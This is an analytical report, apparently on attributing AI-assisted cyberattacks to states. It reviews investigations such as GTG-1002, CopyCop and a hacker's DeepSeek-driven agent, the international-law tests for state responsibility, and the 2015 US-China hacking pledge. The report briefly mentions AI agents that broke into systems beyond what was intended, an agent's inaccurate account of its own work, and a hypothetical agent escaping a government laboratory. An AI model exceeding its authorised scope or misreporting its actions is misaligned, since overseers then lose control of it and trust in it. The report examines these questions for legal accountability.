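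Unit 42 described the hacker as an opportunist and did not claim that he worked for the Chinese government. The agent's targets support this description, since it attacked Chinese systems indiscriminately. But the hacker had also spent several days attacking a government body in Malaysia by conventional means, and later returned through a proxy service that hid his address. Investigators in Malaysia who saw only that activity would have found a Chinese-speaking hacker in China attacking a foreign government, and might reasonably have suspected Beijing. The rest of his files make Beijing's involvement much less likely, although they don't rule out that someone had offered to buy the Malaysian data.

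The agent failed to break into any of its targets. The hacker carried out all the confirmed thefts and break-ins by conventional means. This matters for the first thing B must prove, because a log of a hacker using an AI agent is not evidence that the agent caused the damage. A state could admit that the agent was used and truthfully deny that it caused the damage.

The hacker could have run a DeepSeek model on his own machine but used the company's online service, so DeepSeek would have received his prompts. He took more care with American tools, which he reached through a third-party service that made him harder to trace. OpenAI still flagged and disabled an account that it believes was his before Unit 42 had shared its findings. The account's requests had broken OpenAI's rules, and the company could see them regardless of the name on the account.

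### Has AI doubled the number of state-linked attacks?

In August 2026, TeamT5 claimed that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks after turning to AI. NDTV's report of the claim gives no number of attacks, no dates and no definition of an attack, so there is no baseline for judging the increase.

A count of attacks would still not show how much AI contributed. Suppose groups using AI went from 20 attacks a month to 45, while similar groups without it went from 20 to 40. AI would then account for only about five of the first set's 25 extra attacks. TeamT5 might also be finding more attacks because it is looking harder.

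Official figures for Taiwan show a much smaller rise. According to Lee, the island's National Security Bureau counted 2.4 million attempted intrusions a day on government networks in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025, an increase of about 10%. This doesn't refute TeamT5, because TeamT5 may not have counted every attempt as an attack and the periods may not match.

TeamT5 has more specific evidence about individual groups. It obtained scripts and logs, and named three groups that had used DeepSeek or a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek. A fourth had used Claude inside the network of a Taiwanese technology company. TeamT5 could call these groups state-affiliated because it already knew them, so its findings depend on analysts recognising a group when it attacks again.

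Tracing the sponsor may be getting harder. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) discusses a Chinese espionage group that used AI to expand its stock of malware. Uren expects that, if others do the same, analysts will find it much harder to sort attacks by culprit.

Shared tools also make sponsors hard to trace when no AI is involved. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Cyber menu 2025* notes that Chinese groups often use each other's tools, and that recent attributions have increasingly named the companies that help them instead of a single group. One such company was the start-up that left its screenshots on a shared drive. It had about ten employees and charged 300,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $44,500 to $74,000) for its hacking software, according to NDTV. One customer's activity overlapped with that of Mustang Panda, a group that the US Justice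 Department says the Chinese government backs. An investigator who found the start-up's software on a victim's network would have several suspects, but the company's sales records might show which of them had paid for it.

### How far did each investigation get?

| Case | Where the model ran | Evidence of AI use | Who ran it? | For which state? | What did the government order or know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
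| GTG-1002 | Anthropic's service | Anthropic's logs | A group that Anthropic has not identified publicly | China, according to Anthropic, which published no evidence for this | Not shown |
| LAMEHUG | Hugging Face's service | The malware itself | APT28, with moderate confidence, according to CERT-UA | Russia, if it was APT28 | Not shown |
| CopyCop | Probably the operators' own servers | Model replies left in articles; Dougan's statements | Very likely Dougan, according to Recorded Future | Russia, according to leaked documents and the US Treasury | The GRU reportedly paid for servers and directed part of the work |
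| Taiwan | Unknown | Dream's archive of 1,395 files | Someone who works in Chinese | No state named | Not shown |
| Zhuhai | DeepSeek's service | Files that the agent exposed | A hacker with two known aliases, according to Unit 42 | No state named | Not shown |
| TeamT5's groups | Not always known | Scripts and logs | Groups that TeamT5 already knew | China, according to TeamT5 | Not shown |

Newer cases could change the answer. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes breaches that attackers carried out with Cairn, an open-source framework for AI agents. The security company Deepwatch describes a campaign that combined a DeepSeek model with Anthropic's Claude Code software, and attributes it "with high confidence to suspected Chinese state-sponsored operators". That wording leaves it unclear whether Deepwatch is confident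 of the state link or only suspects it.

The table includes only cases where someone had already found signs of AI, so it makes proving that an attacker used AI look easier than it is. If an AI agent leaves no distinctive trace, investigators will probably record its work as ordinary hacking.

Investigators were also lucky. They learned of the Taiwan and Zhuhai operations in detail because the attackers' files were open to anyone on the internet. If there were ten such operations in 2026, these two exposures would be 20% of them, but if there were 1,000, they would be 0.2%. Nobody knows the real number, so a sponsor can't use these cases to estimate how likely it is to get caught.

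These cases also can't show whether open-weight models make sponsors harder to trace on average. GTG-1002 and CopyCop differ in where the model ran, but GTG-1002 was also espionage while CopyCop was propaganda, and only CopyCop had an operator who explained his methods on television. If the reports about the GRU are right, CopyCop still shows that a sponsor can be exposed even when its proxy runs the model privately. GTG-1002 shows that even when a developer has a full log and accuses a state, the public may be unable to check the accusation.

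To measure the difference, researchers would need to start with intrusions that victims reported, whether or not anyone suspected AI. They could look for signs of AI in all of them, then compare how often investigators found a sponsor in the intrusions with such signs and in those without. Even that sample would leave out intrusions that no victim noticed.

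## When does the law treat the act of a proxy or an AI agent as the state's own?

The investigators in those cases wanted to know who was behind an operation. Legal attribution also requires that the operator's relationship with the government was close enough in one of the ways international law recognises.

The main rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as existing law. Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations, and B would have to establish both.

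A state commits a wrongful act only if it breaches a legal obligation. Breaking a promise like the US–China understandings is therefore not itself a wrongful act if the leaders did not intend the promise to be legally binding. B could still complain that the attack on its water utility violated its sovereignty or interfered unlawfully in its affairs, but it could not claim in law that A had broken its promise about AI.

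The default rule on attribution also favours A, because a state is not normally responsible for what private people and companies do. However, four of the Articles could still apply to the company that attacked the utility.

### Could A answer for what the company did?

Under Article 4, the conduct of a state organ is the conduct of the state. Ministries, armies and intelligence services are organs, and an official's rank makes no difference. Chatham House's examples include military hacking units such as China's Unit 61398. A group with no official status can also count as an organ if it depends on the state so completely that it is only the state's instrument. A's company has other customers and chooses its own work, so it almost certainly doesn't qualify. Even if A owned the company, its acts would not automatically be A's, since international law generally treats companies as separate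 from their owners.

The officer who hired the company, by contrast, works for an organ of A, so when he places an order or pays an invoice, that counts as A's own act. B may therefore have a complaint about A's conduct even if it can't attribute the attack to A.

Article 5 covers people and companies outside the government that a state's law has empowered to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm that runs a prison. It applies only when they are acting in that role. An ordinary contract for hacking services would not normally be enough. If A had passed a law licensing companies to carry out cyber operations abroad, B could rely on Article 5, but a government that wants to deny an operation is unlikely to pass such a law.

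B's best chance is Article 8, which applies when a person or group acts on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. The instructions, direction or control must relate to the specific conduct that broke the rule. An intercepted message telling the company to send its agent against the utility would therefore meet this test, but a general contract would not. According to Chatham House, a state isn't responsible merely because it paid a proxy, suggested targets, encouraged the proxy from a distance or knowingly ignored what it was doing.

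A might say that its intelligence service had commissioned only a study of weaknesses in water systems. In general, a state that gives a contractor lawful instructions is not responsible if the contractor carries them out unlawfully. A's responsibility would depend on whether the unlawful act was incidental to the job or clearly went beyond it. If the service had told the company to break in and find out whether an intruder could reach the pumps, and the pumps stopped during the attempt, B could argue that the damage was incidental to the job. B's case would be much weaker if the service had asked for a review of published research.

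For a contractor like i-Soon, whether the law treats an intrusion as the state's act may vary from case to case. If a ministry ordered the break-in, it is the state's act under Article 8. If the company broke in on its own initiative and the ministry bought the data a month later, the purchase is the state's act, but the break-in probably isn't. B would then have to find a rule that forbids the purchase.

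Under Article 11, private conduct also becomes the state's own if the state later acknowledges and adopts it. In November 1979, militants seized the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) did not treat the initial seizure as Iran's act. But Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities then approved the occupation and decided to continue it to put pressure on the United States, and the Court held that the occupation was an act of Iran from that point on.

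A state does not adopt an act as its own merely by praising it. Chatham House thinks that President Putin's remarks in 2017, when he raised the theoretical possibility that patriotic hackers had interfered in American elections, would probably not amount to adoption. B would have a weak case if A only congratulated the company, but if A offered to have the pumps turned back on in return for a trade concession, B could argue that A had made the attack its own.

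Governments have long avoided saying whether proxies acted for them. In 1960 a group of Israelis captured the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Buenos Aires and took him to Israel. When Argentina complained to the UN Security Council, Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir, called the captors a "volunteer group" and neither admitted nor denied that her government was involved. The Council's resolution nevertheless implied that Israel had at least known of the plan and consented to it. Israel also put Eichmann on trial, which made it hard to regard the capture as purely private.

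### How much control have courts required?

The ICJ set the strict version of the control test in *Nicaragua v. United States* in 1986. In the early 1980s the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua argued that this made the United States responsible for everything the Contras did, including killing civilians. The Court held that this support was not enough, even if American officials had helped to choose targets and plan operations, because the Contras could still have committed the abuses without American direction. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place.

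The United States still lost much of the case, because the Court held it responsible for its own acts. The Court found that it had intervened unlawfully in Nicaragua and broken the ban on the use of force by arming and training the Contras. The Court also held it responsible for mines in Nicaraguan ports. The people who laid them were proxies too, but the United States paid them, and its agents instructed and supervised them. A state can therefore be responsible for one proxy operation and not for another.

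The Yugoslavia tribunal adopted the looser test in 1999, in the appeal of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb tried for crimes against non-Serbs. Some of the charges applied only if the war was an international conflict, so the judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb forces were acting on behalf of Yugoslavia. They held that overall control was enough for an organised armed group. Providing money and equipment was not sufficient. Yugoslavia also had to help plan and supervise the group's military operations, but it did not have to order each one. For individuals and unorganised groups, the judges still required specific instructions or later public approval.

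Bosnia asked the ICJ to use the overall control test in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007). In July 1995 the Bosnian Serb army had killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica, which the Court found to be genocide. Serbia had supported that army heavily and paid some of its officers. But the Court found that the army was not completely dependent on Serbia, and that nobody had proved Serbia ordered or effectively controlled the massacre. The Court rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility because it stretched the necessary connection with the state "almost to breaking point". The judges accepted that the test might suit the different question in Tadić's case.

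The Court did find Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide. Serbian leaders had influence over the Bosnian Serbs and knew there was a serious risk of mass killing, yet they showed no sign of trying to stop it. Bosnia received no financial compensation because it had not shown that Serbian efforts would have averted the massacre. The duty to prevent came from the Genocide Convention. Governments disagree about whether a general duty of due diligence applies in the same way to hacking from their territory.

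In July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights dealt with a closer relationship between a state and its proxy. *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* concerned, among other things, the fighting in eastern Ukraine and the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in 2014, which killed 298 people. In a passage that Chatham House quotes, the Court treated the armed separatists as Russian state organs under Article 4 from the date they were formally integrated into the Russian military hierarchy. Once a group has that status, nobody needs to show that the government directed a particular operation. The Court did not need to settle who had fired the missile at MH17, because it held Russia responsible for the acts of both the separatists and its own soldiers.

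The relationship between a state and its proxy can therefore change during a conflict, so B would have to prove what it was on the day of the attack. Chatham House gives the example of Wagner, whose former operations in Africa came more directly under Russia's defence ministry after Prigozhin died in 2023. Applied to A and the company, the tests would work roughly like this:

| What B can prove | Effective control | Overall control |
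|---|---|---|
| A's service paid the company for hacking in general | Not met | Not met |
| The service also helped to plan and supervise the company's operations, but nothing links it to the attack on the utility | Not met | Possibly met, if a company counts as an organised group |
| The service ordered the attack | No need to prove control, because instructions are enough | No need to prove control, because instructions are enough |
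| A had made the company part of the service | No need to prove control, because the company is an organ | No need to prove control, because the company is an organ |

The choice between the two tests matters only in the second row. The published evidence about QTFY mostly concerns its business with the Chinese state, and it might not be enough for an accuser to establish even the facts in that row.

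### Should the threshold be lower in cyberspace?

Some lawyers argue that a test the ICJ developed for armed rebels doesn't suit hackers. As Chatham House summarises their reasoning, when the current rules took shape, proxies fought mainly with weapons that only states could supply, so a sponsor left evidence such as shipments and training camps. Hackers can now buy or download what they need without a government's help. These lawyers would accept overall control or an even weaker standard, "soft control", so that a state could not escape responsibility by leaving the operational details to its proxy.

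Alternatives Humanitaires (2026), a journal on humanitarian work, similarly argues that AI weapons make it extremely hard to prove that a state directed a violation, because humans lose control, algorithms are opaque and chains of decision-making are weaker. It therefore finds overall control better suited to AI than the ICJ's test.

Both arguments identify a real problem of proof, but neither shows that the overall control test would solve it. A group that needs no weapons, money or training from a state may also receive no planning or supervision from it, in which case it wouldn't meet this looser test either. The argument about opaque algorithms also confuses a person's control over a machine with a government's control over a company. Proving that an intelligence service told a contractor to attack a water utility doesn't require understanding why an AI model chose a command.

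An overall control test could also attribute too much to a state. Suppose A's service plans and supervises most of the company's work, but another customer secretly orders the attack on the utility. If A is responsible for everything the company does, B could hold A responsible for an attack that A knew nothing about. A narrower rule could attribute only the work that the company did for the service, but then B would again have to prove that the company carried out the attack for A. The United States, which relies on contractors for its own cyber operations, would also have to accept any rule it wanted to use against China.

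Chatham House's objections to the reformers' proposal are mainly political. Governments would probably need years to agree on a new threshold, and those that benefit from attribution being difficult have no reason to agree. Chatham House thinks it would be better to hold states responsible for harbouring and inciting hackers on their territory. It notes that overall control is generally considered sufficient in the law of armed conflict, which leaves somewhat more room for a lower threshold in wartime. But the ICJ's judgment in *Bosnia v. Serbia* is still a strong authority against using overall control to decide whether a state is responsible.

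Governments have also made little use of the rules they have. They have often publicly blamed other states for cyber operations, but Chatham House found that no state had explicitly tied such an accusation to a breach of international law, though some had mentioned international rules in general terms. Governments disagree about how some rules apply to hacking, including the rule on sovereignty. They may also hold back because they fear retaliation, or because they carry out such operations themselves and want to keep the law vague. Some lack evidence they could defend. No court has yet heard a dispute between states about a cyber operation, so nobody knows how judges would apply these tests.

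A government that avoids legal language gives up grounds for taking countermeasures. These are normally illegal acts, such as disabling servers in the responsible state, that the law allows the victim of a wrongful act to take if they are proportionate, don't involve force and are meant to make that state comply with its obligations. If B takes countermeasures against A and has the attribution wrong, B may itself have committed a wrongful act. Expelling A's diplomats is lawful even if the attribution is wrong.

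### Can A blame the AI agent?

The break-ins by OpenAI's agents, and similar ones that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, have made it easier to believe a state that says its agent went further than anyone intended. Whether this excuse helps the state legally depends heavily on who was running the agent.

If A's intelligence service runs the agent itself, Article 4 applies because the service is a state organ. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for what an organ does in its official capacity, even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. A would therefore be responsible even if it had ordered everyone to leave the utility alone. It would also be responsible if a junior officer went too far, provided that he was acting as an officer and not, for example, settling a private quarrel.

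This rule is much older than AI. In the Caire case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French citizen, took him to their barracks when he didn't pay, and shot him. The commission that heard the claim held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their official status and the means it gave them, even if they had exceeded their powers. Spain defended the rule in 1898, when governments were still arguing about it, saying that without it there would usually be "no practical way of proving" whether an official had acted on orders. B would have the same difficulty proving whether an AI agent had acted on orders.

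Article 7 concerns organs and people, however, and an AI agent is software. In international law an "agent" usually means somebody who acts for a state, and the shared name does not show that a computer program qualifies. Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that attribution always depends on human conduct. If an operator has no real influence over what a system does, the operator's conduct may be too weak a basis for holding the state responsible. She concludes that lawyers should then look at the people who decided to adopt the system, set its limits and switch it on.

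She bases attribution on the operator's acts when he really controls an AI tool, for example because he can check its output with his own eyes. When a system acts alone once activated, she considers the decision to deploy it a better basis. Many systems fall between these, with a person who formally approves each recommendation but has no time or means to judge it. Responsibility can then rest on the operator or on those who put the system into service, depending on how much control the operator really had.

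In Boutin's last, hypothetical situation, a future AI has evolved beyond human control, and its link to any human act might be too weak to support attribution. A court could treat the AI itself as acting on the state's instructions under Article 8, and Article 7 would cover acts that went against those instructions. Boutin doubts this is wise, because it would suggest that AI systems have some kind of moral agency or legal personality. She prefers to keep people in charge and hold the state responsible through them.

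Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that if a military cyber command fields an autonomous system, Article 4 applies no matter who or what carried out the individual action. They think relying on Article 8 here makes the case harder than necessary, because its control test is for people and groups outside the state.

The two approaches would usually lead to the same result, since somebody in the service must have started the agent. They could differ if an agent escaped from a government laboratory and attacked a utility that nobody had mentioned to it. On the simpler view, the attack would be the state's act because the system belonged to a state organ. Boutin would look for a human act or omission that contributed to the attack, such as a decision to run the test with poor safeguards. She would probably find one, and she concludes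 that military AI creates no "responsibility gap" for states.

An accident may still matter when a court decides whether A broke a rule. State responsibility does not generally require fault, but a particular rule may require intent. If A promised not to "use AI agents to attack" water systems, it could accept that its agent stopped the pumps and still argue that an accident in a test is not an attack. It would have more trouble claiming force majeure, the defence that an irresistible or unforeseen event made it impossible to comply. A state cannot use that defence if its own conduct caused the situation, and A built or bought the agent and turned it on.

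If A says that it had no idea how the agent would behave, it may also be admitting a separate breach. Boutin argues that a state's duties begin when it develops or buys military AI, because it must ensure that the system can comply with the laws of war and human rights law. A government that buys an agent without testing it cannot excuse itself by citing trade secrecy or the complexity of the technology. In some cases B could therefore complain about the purchase or the lack of testing as well as the attack.

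The excuse is more useful to A if the company runs the agent. Article 7 doesn't apply to an ordinary contractor, so B must first show that the company's conduct falls under Article 8. If A had effective control of the operation, A is responsible even if the company or its agent ignored a particular instruction. If A only gave an instruction, B has to show that what the agent did was incidental to the job. A can say that it asked for one thing, the company asked its agent for another, and the agent did a third. No international court has decided such a case.

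The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic also happened at private companies. Under these rules, the United States did not become responsible for them merely because the companies are American. To hold it responsible, a foreign government would have had to show that American officials directed or controlled the conduct or later adopted it, or else rely on a duty to prevent such harm.

It is harder to convict a person than to hold a state responsible, and acquitting an officer would not clear the officer's government. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2023) accepts that some military AI may create conceptual difficulties for individual responsibility. Malik and colleagues explain one of them through the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander. In 2004 the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges held that "knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does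 not suffice" to convict a superior for his subordinates' crimes. An officer who knows only that an agent could misbehave may therefore escape conviction. The International Criminal Court's statute has a broader standard for military commanders, which includes what they should have known, but a fast-moving agent may do the damage before anyone has any warning.

### Who deployed the agent, and who authorised it?

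Malik and colleagues divide attribution for autonomous cyber operations into three levels, and proving one does not prove another. Technical attribution identifies which state's system carried out the operation. Operational attribution uses a record of the deployment to identify the unit or commander that configured and activated the system. Command attribution depends on whether the commander who authorised the system knew, or should have known, what kind of acts it would carry out and failed to take reasonable steps against unlawful ones.

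They use "technical attribution" more narrowly than most people do, to mean tracing an act to a state's system. In the invented case, B might trace the agent to the company and still not have technical attribution in this sense. The division is still helpful because it separates the owner of a system from the person who launched it and the person who approved the launch. For example, an agent could belong to A's army and run on a stolen account, or an officer could launch it after his superiors had approved something else.

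B would not need all three levels to hold A responsible. If an organ of A deployed the agent, Article 4 applies whether or not a particular commander foresaw the damage. Command attribution is mainly useful for prosecuting that commander. A could exploit confusion on this point by presenting the lack of a guilty commander as proof that the state had done nothing wrong.

Malik and colleagues applied the levels to three past operations:

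| Operation | Technical | Operational | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, against Iran's centrifuges | Strong | Unsatisfied | Unsatisfied |
| NotPetya, destructive malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017 | Resolved | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Volt Typhoon, a campaign inside US infrastructure that Washington attributes to China | Weak | Undocumented | Unresolvable |

The results don't fully support the paper's claim that legal attribution is "resolvable", because no public records of the deployment or its approval exist for any of the three cases. For NotPetya, though, American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, a Russian state organ. If the charges are right, Russia is responsible for their conduct even without a published order. The cases also provide little evidence about AI agents. Stuxnet and NotPetya were not AI agents in the sense used here, and the paper calls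 Volt Typhoon's movement through networks "AI-driven" but offers no evidence of its own.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, proposes a treaty clause to stop states from blaming autonomous systems for harm. A state that authorises an autonomous cyber system would be responsible for harm the system causes within the limits of its authorisation, even if no person chose the individual target. The state could avoid responsibility by showing both that its human control over the system scored above a threshold and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits.

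For a system that a state organ runs, the proposed clause could be weaker than existing law. Article 7 attributes an organ's conduct to the state even when the organ exceeds its authority, but the clause covers only harm within the authorised limits. If the clause replaced Article 7, A could claim that its agent had exceeded those limits. A treaty would need to make clear that Article 7 still applied.

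A system can get a passing control score even if nobody can check what it did. The control score is a weighted average of five scores between 0 and 1. The ability to stop the system counts for 30%, understanding it and predicting its actions for 25% each, and the time available to intervene and the ability to audit it for 10% each. Nayak and colleagues describe the weights as illustrative. For a target that is 85% likely to be civilian, their formula sets the threshold at 0.875, so a system with no surviving log but perfect scores in the other four areas would pass with 0.90. For a purely civilian target such as B's utility, the threshold is 0.98, and the same system would fail. Nayak and colleagues also recommend checking each score separately, but the clause doesn't require this.

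### Which records could tell an accident from an order?

The most useful record would be the authorisation signed before the agent started. If it approved a test on A's own equipment, with outside networks blocked, the claim of an accident would be more believable. If it listed the utility as a target, A would have almost no defence. Investigators would then compare the authorisation with what the agent and the people around it did.

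| Record | Would suggest an accident | Would suggest an order |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Approves a test or a different target | Names the utility, or water systems in general |
| Instructions and settings | Forbid outside networks or limit the agent's tools | Contain the utility's addresses; someone turned off limits beforehand |
| Log of the agent's actions | The agent leaves its task without a new instruction | A person steers the agent or approves its next steps |
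| Alarms and stop commands | Staff try to stop the agent once they notice | Staff read its progress reports and let it continue |
| Payments and messages afterwards | The service questions the company and alerts B | The service pays for the result or uses the access |

None of these is decisive alone. A company might be paid after an accident because it had finished the rest of its contract, and staff may fail to press a stop button because they are asleep. An officer who wants an excuse can also write a vague instruction, such as "see how far you can get", and leave the agent to choose the target. The log would then look much like the log of an accident. Investigators would have to ask what the officer knew about the agent's behaviour and whether he had given similar instructions before, with similar results.

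A log has to be complete and hard to alter. An agent's own account of its work can be wrong, as the GTG-1002 operation showed, so investigators would want a record that the surrounding software made automatically. B could compare the times in that record with those on the utility's machines. If A's log records an emergency stop at 10:05 but the agent was still sending commands to the pumps at 11:00, either the stop failed or the log is false.

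It would also help if someone outside the service held a copy from the start. Malik and colleagues propose that the executive notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous offensive system that could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would tell the committee the intended targets and the foreseeable side effects. The committee could also question the reviewers in closed session, since a false story is harder to maintain under questioning than in a written summary. But they found that at most one of the six national oversight bodies they compared, the US congressional intelligence committees, could lawfully receive such a notice today, and only for some operations.

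That notice would go to A's legislators, not to B, and would cover a system that A had officially authorised. If the service had hired the company by telephone, the legislators would have received no notice.

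## What have earlier agreements required of states whose private actors break the rules?

The control tests decide whether a company's attack counts as the state's own act. An agreement can also require the state to stop the company or help the victim investigate, and a breach of those duties may be much easier to prove than control. The closest precedent for a US–China promise about AI is the two countries' September 2015 promise not to steal each other's trade secrets by hacking.

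### What did the 2015 pledge require?

President Barack Obama and President Xi announced a political pledge, not a treaty, during Xi's visit to Washington. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The commitment restricted only this use of hacking, so both countries could keep their hackers and go on spying on each other's ministries and armed forces.

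An accuser had to prove that somebody had stolen business secrets, that the other government had done it or knowingly supported it, and that the purpose was to help companies. The phrase "knowingly support" covers more than the ICJ's effective control test, since a government can support a theft without directing it, but an accuser also needs evidence of what officials knew.

The two governments also promised to answer each other's requests for help and, as far as their own laws allowed, to investigate cybercrimes, collect electronic evidence and act against malicious activity coming from their territory. Senior officials were to meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had responded, with a hotline for disputes. A failure to respond is far easier to prove than state sponsorship, because the accuser has its own request and any reply it received.

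Xi had already raised the problem of private hackers. According to the White House transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama told reporters that Xi had said he could not guarantee the behaviour of each of 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this, saying he couldn't guarantee every American's actions either. He wanted Xi to show that China was not sponsoring the theft and that it would enforce the law when it learned of private hacking. Xi's point was reasonable, but China could also use it to excuse any later theft by a company.

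### Did hacking fall because of the pledge?

The best-known measurement is *Redline Drawn* (2016), which the American security company FireEye published nine months after the pledge. FireEye reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or supporting Chinese interests. It found 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries.

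The number of break-ins active each month fell from more than 60 in February 2013 to a handful in April 2016, according to the press report in China Watch Canada's *Chinese hacking activity down sharply* (2016). FireEye's chart includes a break-in in every month it was active, so one that lasted six months would presumably appear six times.

Chinese economic cyber espionage in the US began to decline in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. NDTV's *Chinese economic cyber espionage plummets in the US* reports that it fell 90% over two years, most sharply in the summer of 2015, just before Xi's visit. FireEye thought that sharp drop might have been arranged to avoid bad publicity during the visit.

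After China's pledge, thirteen groups kept breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. Hackers had got into one American technology company by August 2015, and they later collected files about navigation software in an operation that lasted until March 2016. Navigation software has military as well as commercial uses, and FireEye pointed out that such a theft is hard to classify without knowing who used the data. These break-ins therefore don't prove that China broke its promise.

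FireEye could count only the intrusions it could see, which depended partly on who its customers were. Its figures would also have fallen if the hackers had become better at hiding. Some hackers also switched to victims in other countries, which can make a pledge between two countries look more successful than it was. One group apparently stopped attacking American organisations after 2014 but broke into others in Taiwan, India and Japan, sometimes using hijacked servers in the United States.

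FireEye named several possible causes of the decline, including Xi's reform of the PLA, which brought its scattered hacking units under closer control, and his anti-corruption campaign against officials who used state resources for their own purposes. Both changes would have given officers who stole company secrets for private customers good reason to stop. The anti-corruption campaign began early enough to explain the fall in 2014, but the main reorganisation of the PLA's cyber forces came only at the end of 2015.

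Public exposure is another possible explanation for the decline. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant, which FireEye later bought, published a report tying years of corporate theft to the PLA's Unit 61398. In May 2014, shortly before the decline began, US prosecutors charged five officers from that unit. Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant and had just become FireEye's chief executive, attributed the decline to embarrassment over the report and the charges. He had a commercial interest in crediting his own company's report. The indictment fits the timing better, because the decline began more than a year after the report.

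The threat of sanctions is consistent with the drop in the summer of 2015. That April, Obama had authorised sanctions against people and companies involved in serious hacking. By the end of August, newspapers had reported that his officials were preparing to use them against China. A week before Xi arrived, Obama told American business leaders that he was preparing measures to show that the United States was more than "mildly upset". The same threat may well have persuaded Xi to make the pledge, so nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the threat from that of the pledge.

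The decline began a year before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have started it. The pledge may have helped keep hacking low afterwards, but FireEye's data end too soon to show whether it did.

### Did contractors take over the work?

In November 2017 US prosecutors unsealed charges against three men from Boyusec, a Guangzhou company that presented itself as a cybersecurity firm. According to the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2017), they had hacked Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble, an American maker of positioning technology. Only the Trimble theft happened after the pledge. The hackers had read a Moody's economist's emails in 2013 and 2014 and taken about 407 gigabytes of data from Siemens in the summer of 2015.

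The Trimble theft is unusually good evidence of a commercial motive. Trimble was developing a cheap antenna and software that would let a phone or tablet find its position to within a few centimetres. The intended customers were builders, surveyors and farmers, and prosecutors said the project had no military applications. Between December 2015 and March 2016, the hackers allegedly took at least 275 megabytes of data, including designs, production costs and marketing plans. Prosecutors said the files would have helped a competitor but did not allege that any competitor had received them.

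They also didn't allege a tie to the Chinese state. The Justice Department's announcement, *U.S. Charges Three Chinese Hackers Who Work At Internet Security Firm*, doesn't mention a government sponsor. Press reports named different ones. The Washington Free Beacon reported that the Pentagon had linked Boyusec to the MSS, while SiliconANGLE's *Three Chinese nationals indicted over alleged state-sponsored hacking* (2017) cited Reuters for a link to the PLA's Unit 61398.

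China had promised to help with investigations. The Justice Department asked Chinese officials for help with Boyusec at a meeting in October 2017 and got no meaningful response, according to CyberScoop's *DOJ reveals indictment against Chinese cyberspies that stole U.S. business secrets*. If that is right, the United States could criticise China for not helping without first proving who had hired the hackers.

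In December 2018, US prosecutors charged two alleged members of a hacking group known as APT10. According to the Justice Department, the men worked for a Tianjin company called Huaying Haitai and "acted in association with" the Tianjin bureau of China's Ministry of State Security. The group had allegedly been active since about 2006. In one campaign, known as Cloud Hopper, it broke into companies that run other firms' computer systems and used that access to reach the clients' data. China denied supporting or directing the group.

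In this case, the evidence was weakest on the purpose of the theft. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, has high confidence that Cloud Hopper belongs in its *Repository of Cases*, a list of suspected economic espionage, mainly because of the choice of victims and the group's history. But it found no concrete evidence that anyone had used the stolen data to help Chinese businesses. In the Justice Department's *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein spoke only of theft for the "apparent benefit" of Chinese industries.

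The public evidence in each case therefore lacks something that the 2015 wording requires. Prosecutors described a plainly commercial theft at Trimble but named no state sponsor. They named a sponsor for APT10, but nobody has shown publicly that the stolen data reached a company. The US government may have had secret evidence that filled these gaps.

Later charges describe the state's role more directly. The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2021) names a provincial arm of the MSS in Hainan and charges conspiracy to commit economic espionage. In April 2026, Italy extradited a man called Xu, an alleged contract hacker for the MSS, to the United States. According to a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, he worked for a company in Shanghai, likely a front, and allegedly helped steal COVID-19 research from American universities (FDD, 2026). Most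 defendants in such cases have stayed in China, so his trial could test evidence about the MSS that no court has examined. Even a conviction might not show a breach of the pledge, because a government could want COVID-19 research for public health as well as for its drug companies.

Contractors were allegedly hacking long before the pledge, Boyusec's founders since 2011 and APT10 since 2006. Some observers conclude that the pledge led MSS contractors to replace soldiers, and the prosecutions fit that view, moving from PLA officers in 2014 to contractors in 2017 and 2018. But contractors' share of the hacking could also have grown because soldiers did less of it. For example, if soldiers went from 60 thefts a year to 5 while contractors stayed at 20, the contractors' share would rise from 25% to 80%.

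If the later allegations are true, the 2015 pledge failed to end commercial theft by hackers. The evidence that it pushed the theft towards contractors is much weaker. To show such a shift, researchers would need counts of commercial thefts by type of hacker, before and after 2015. FireEye did not publish such counts, and it doubted that the 72 groups it studied all received the same level of state direction.

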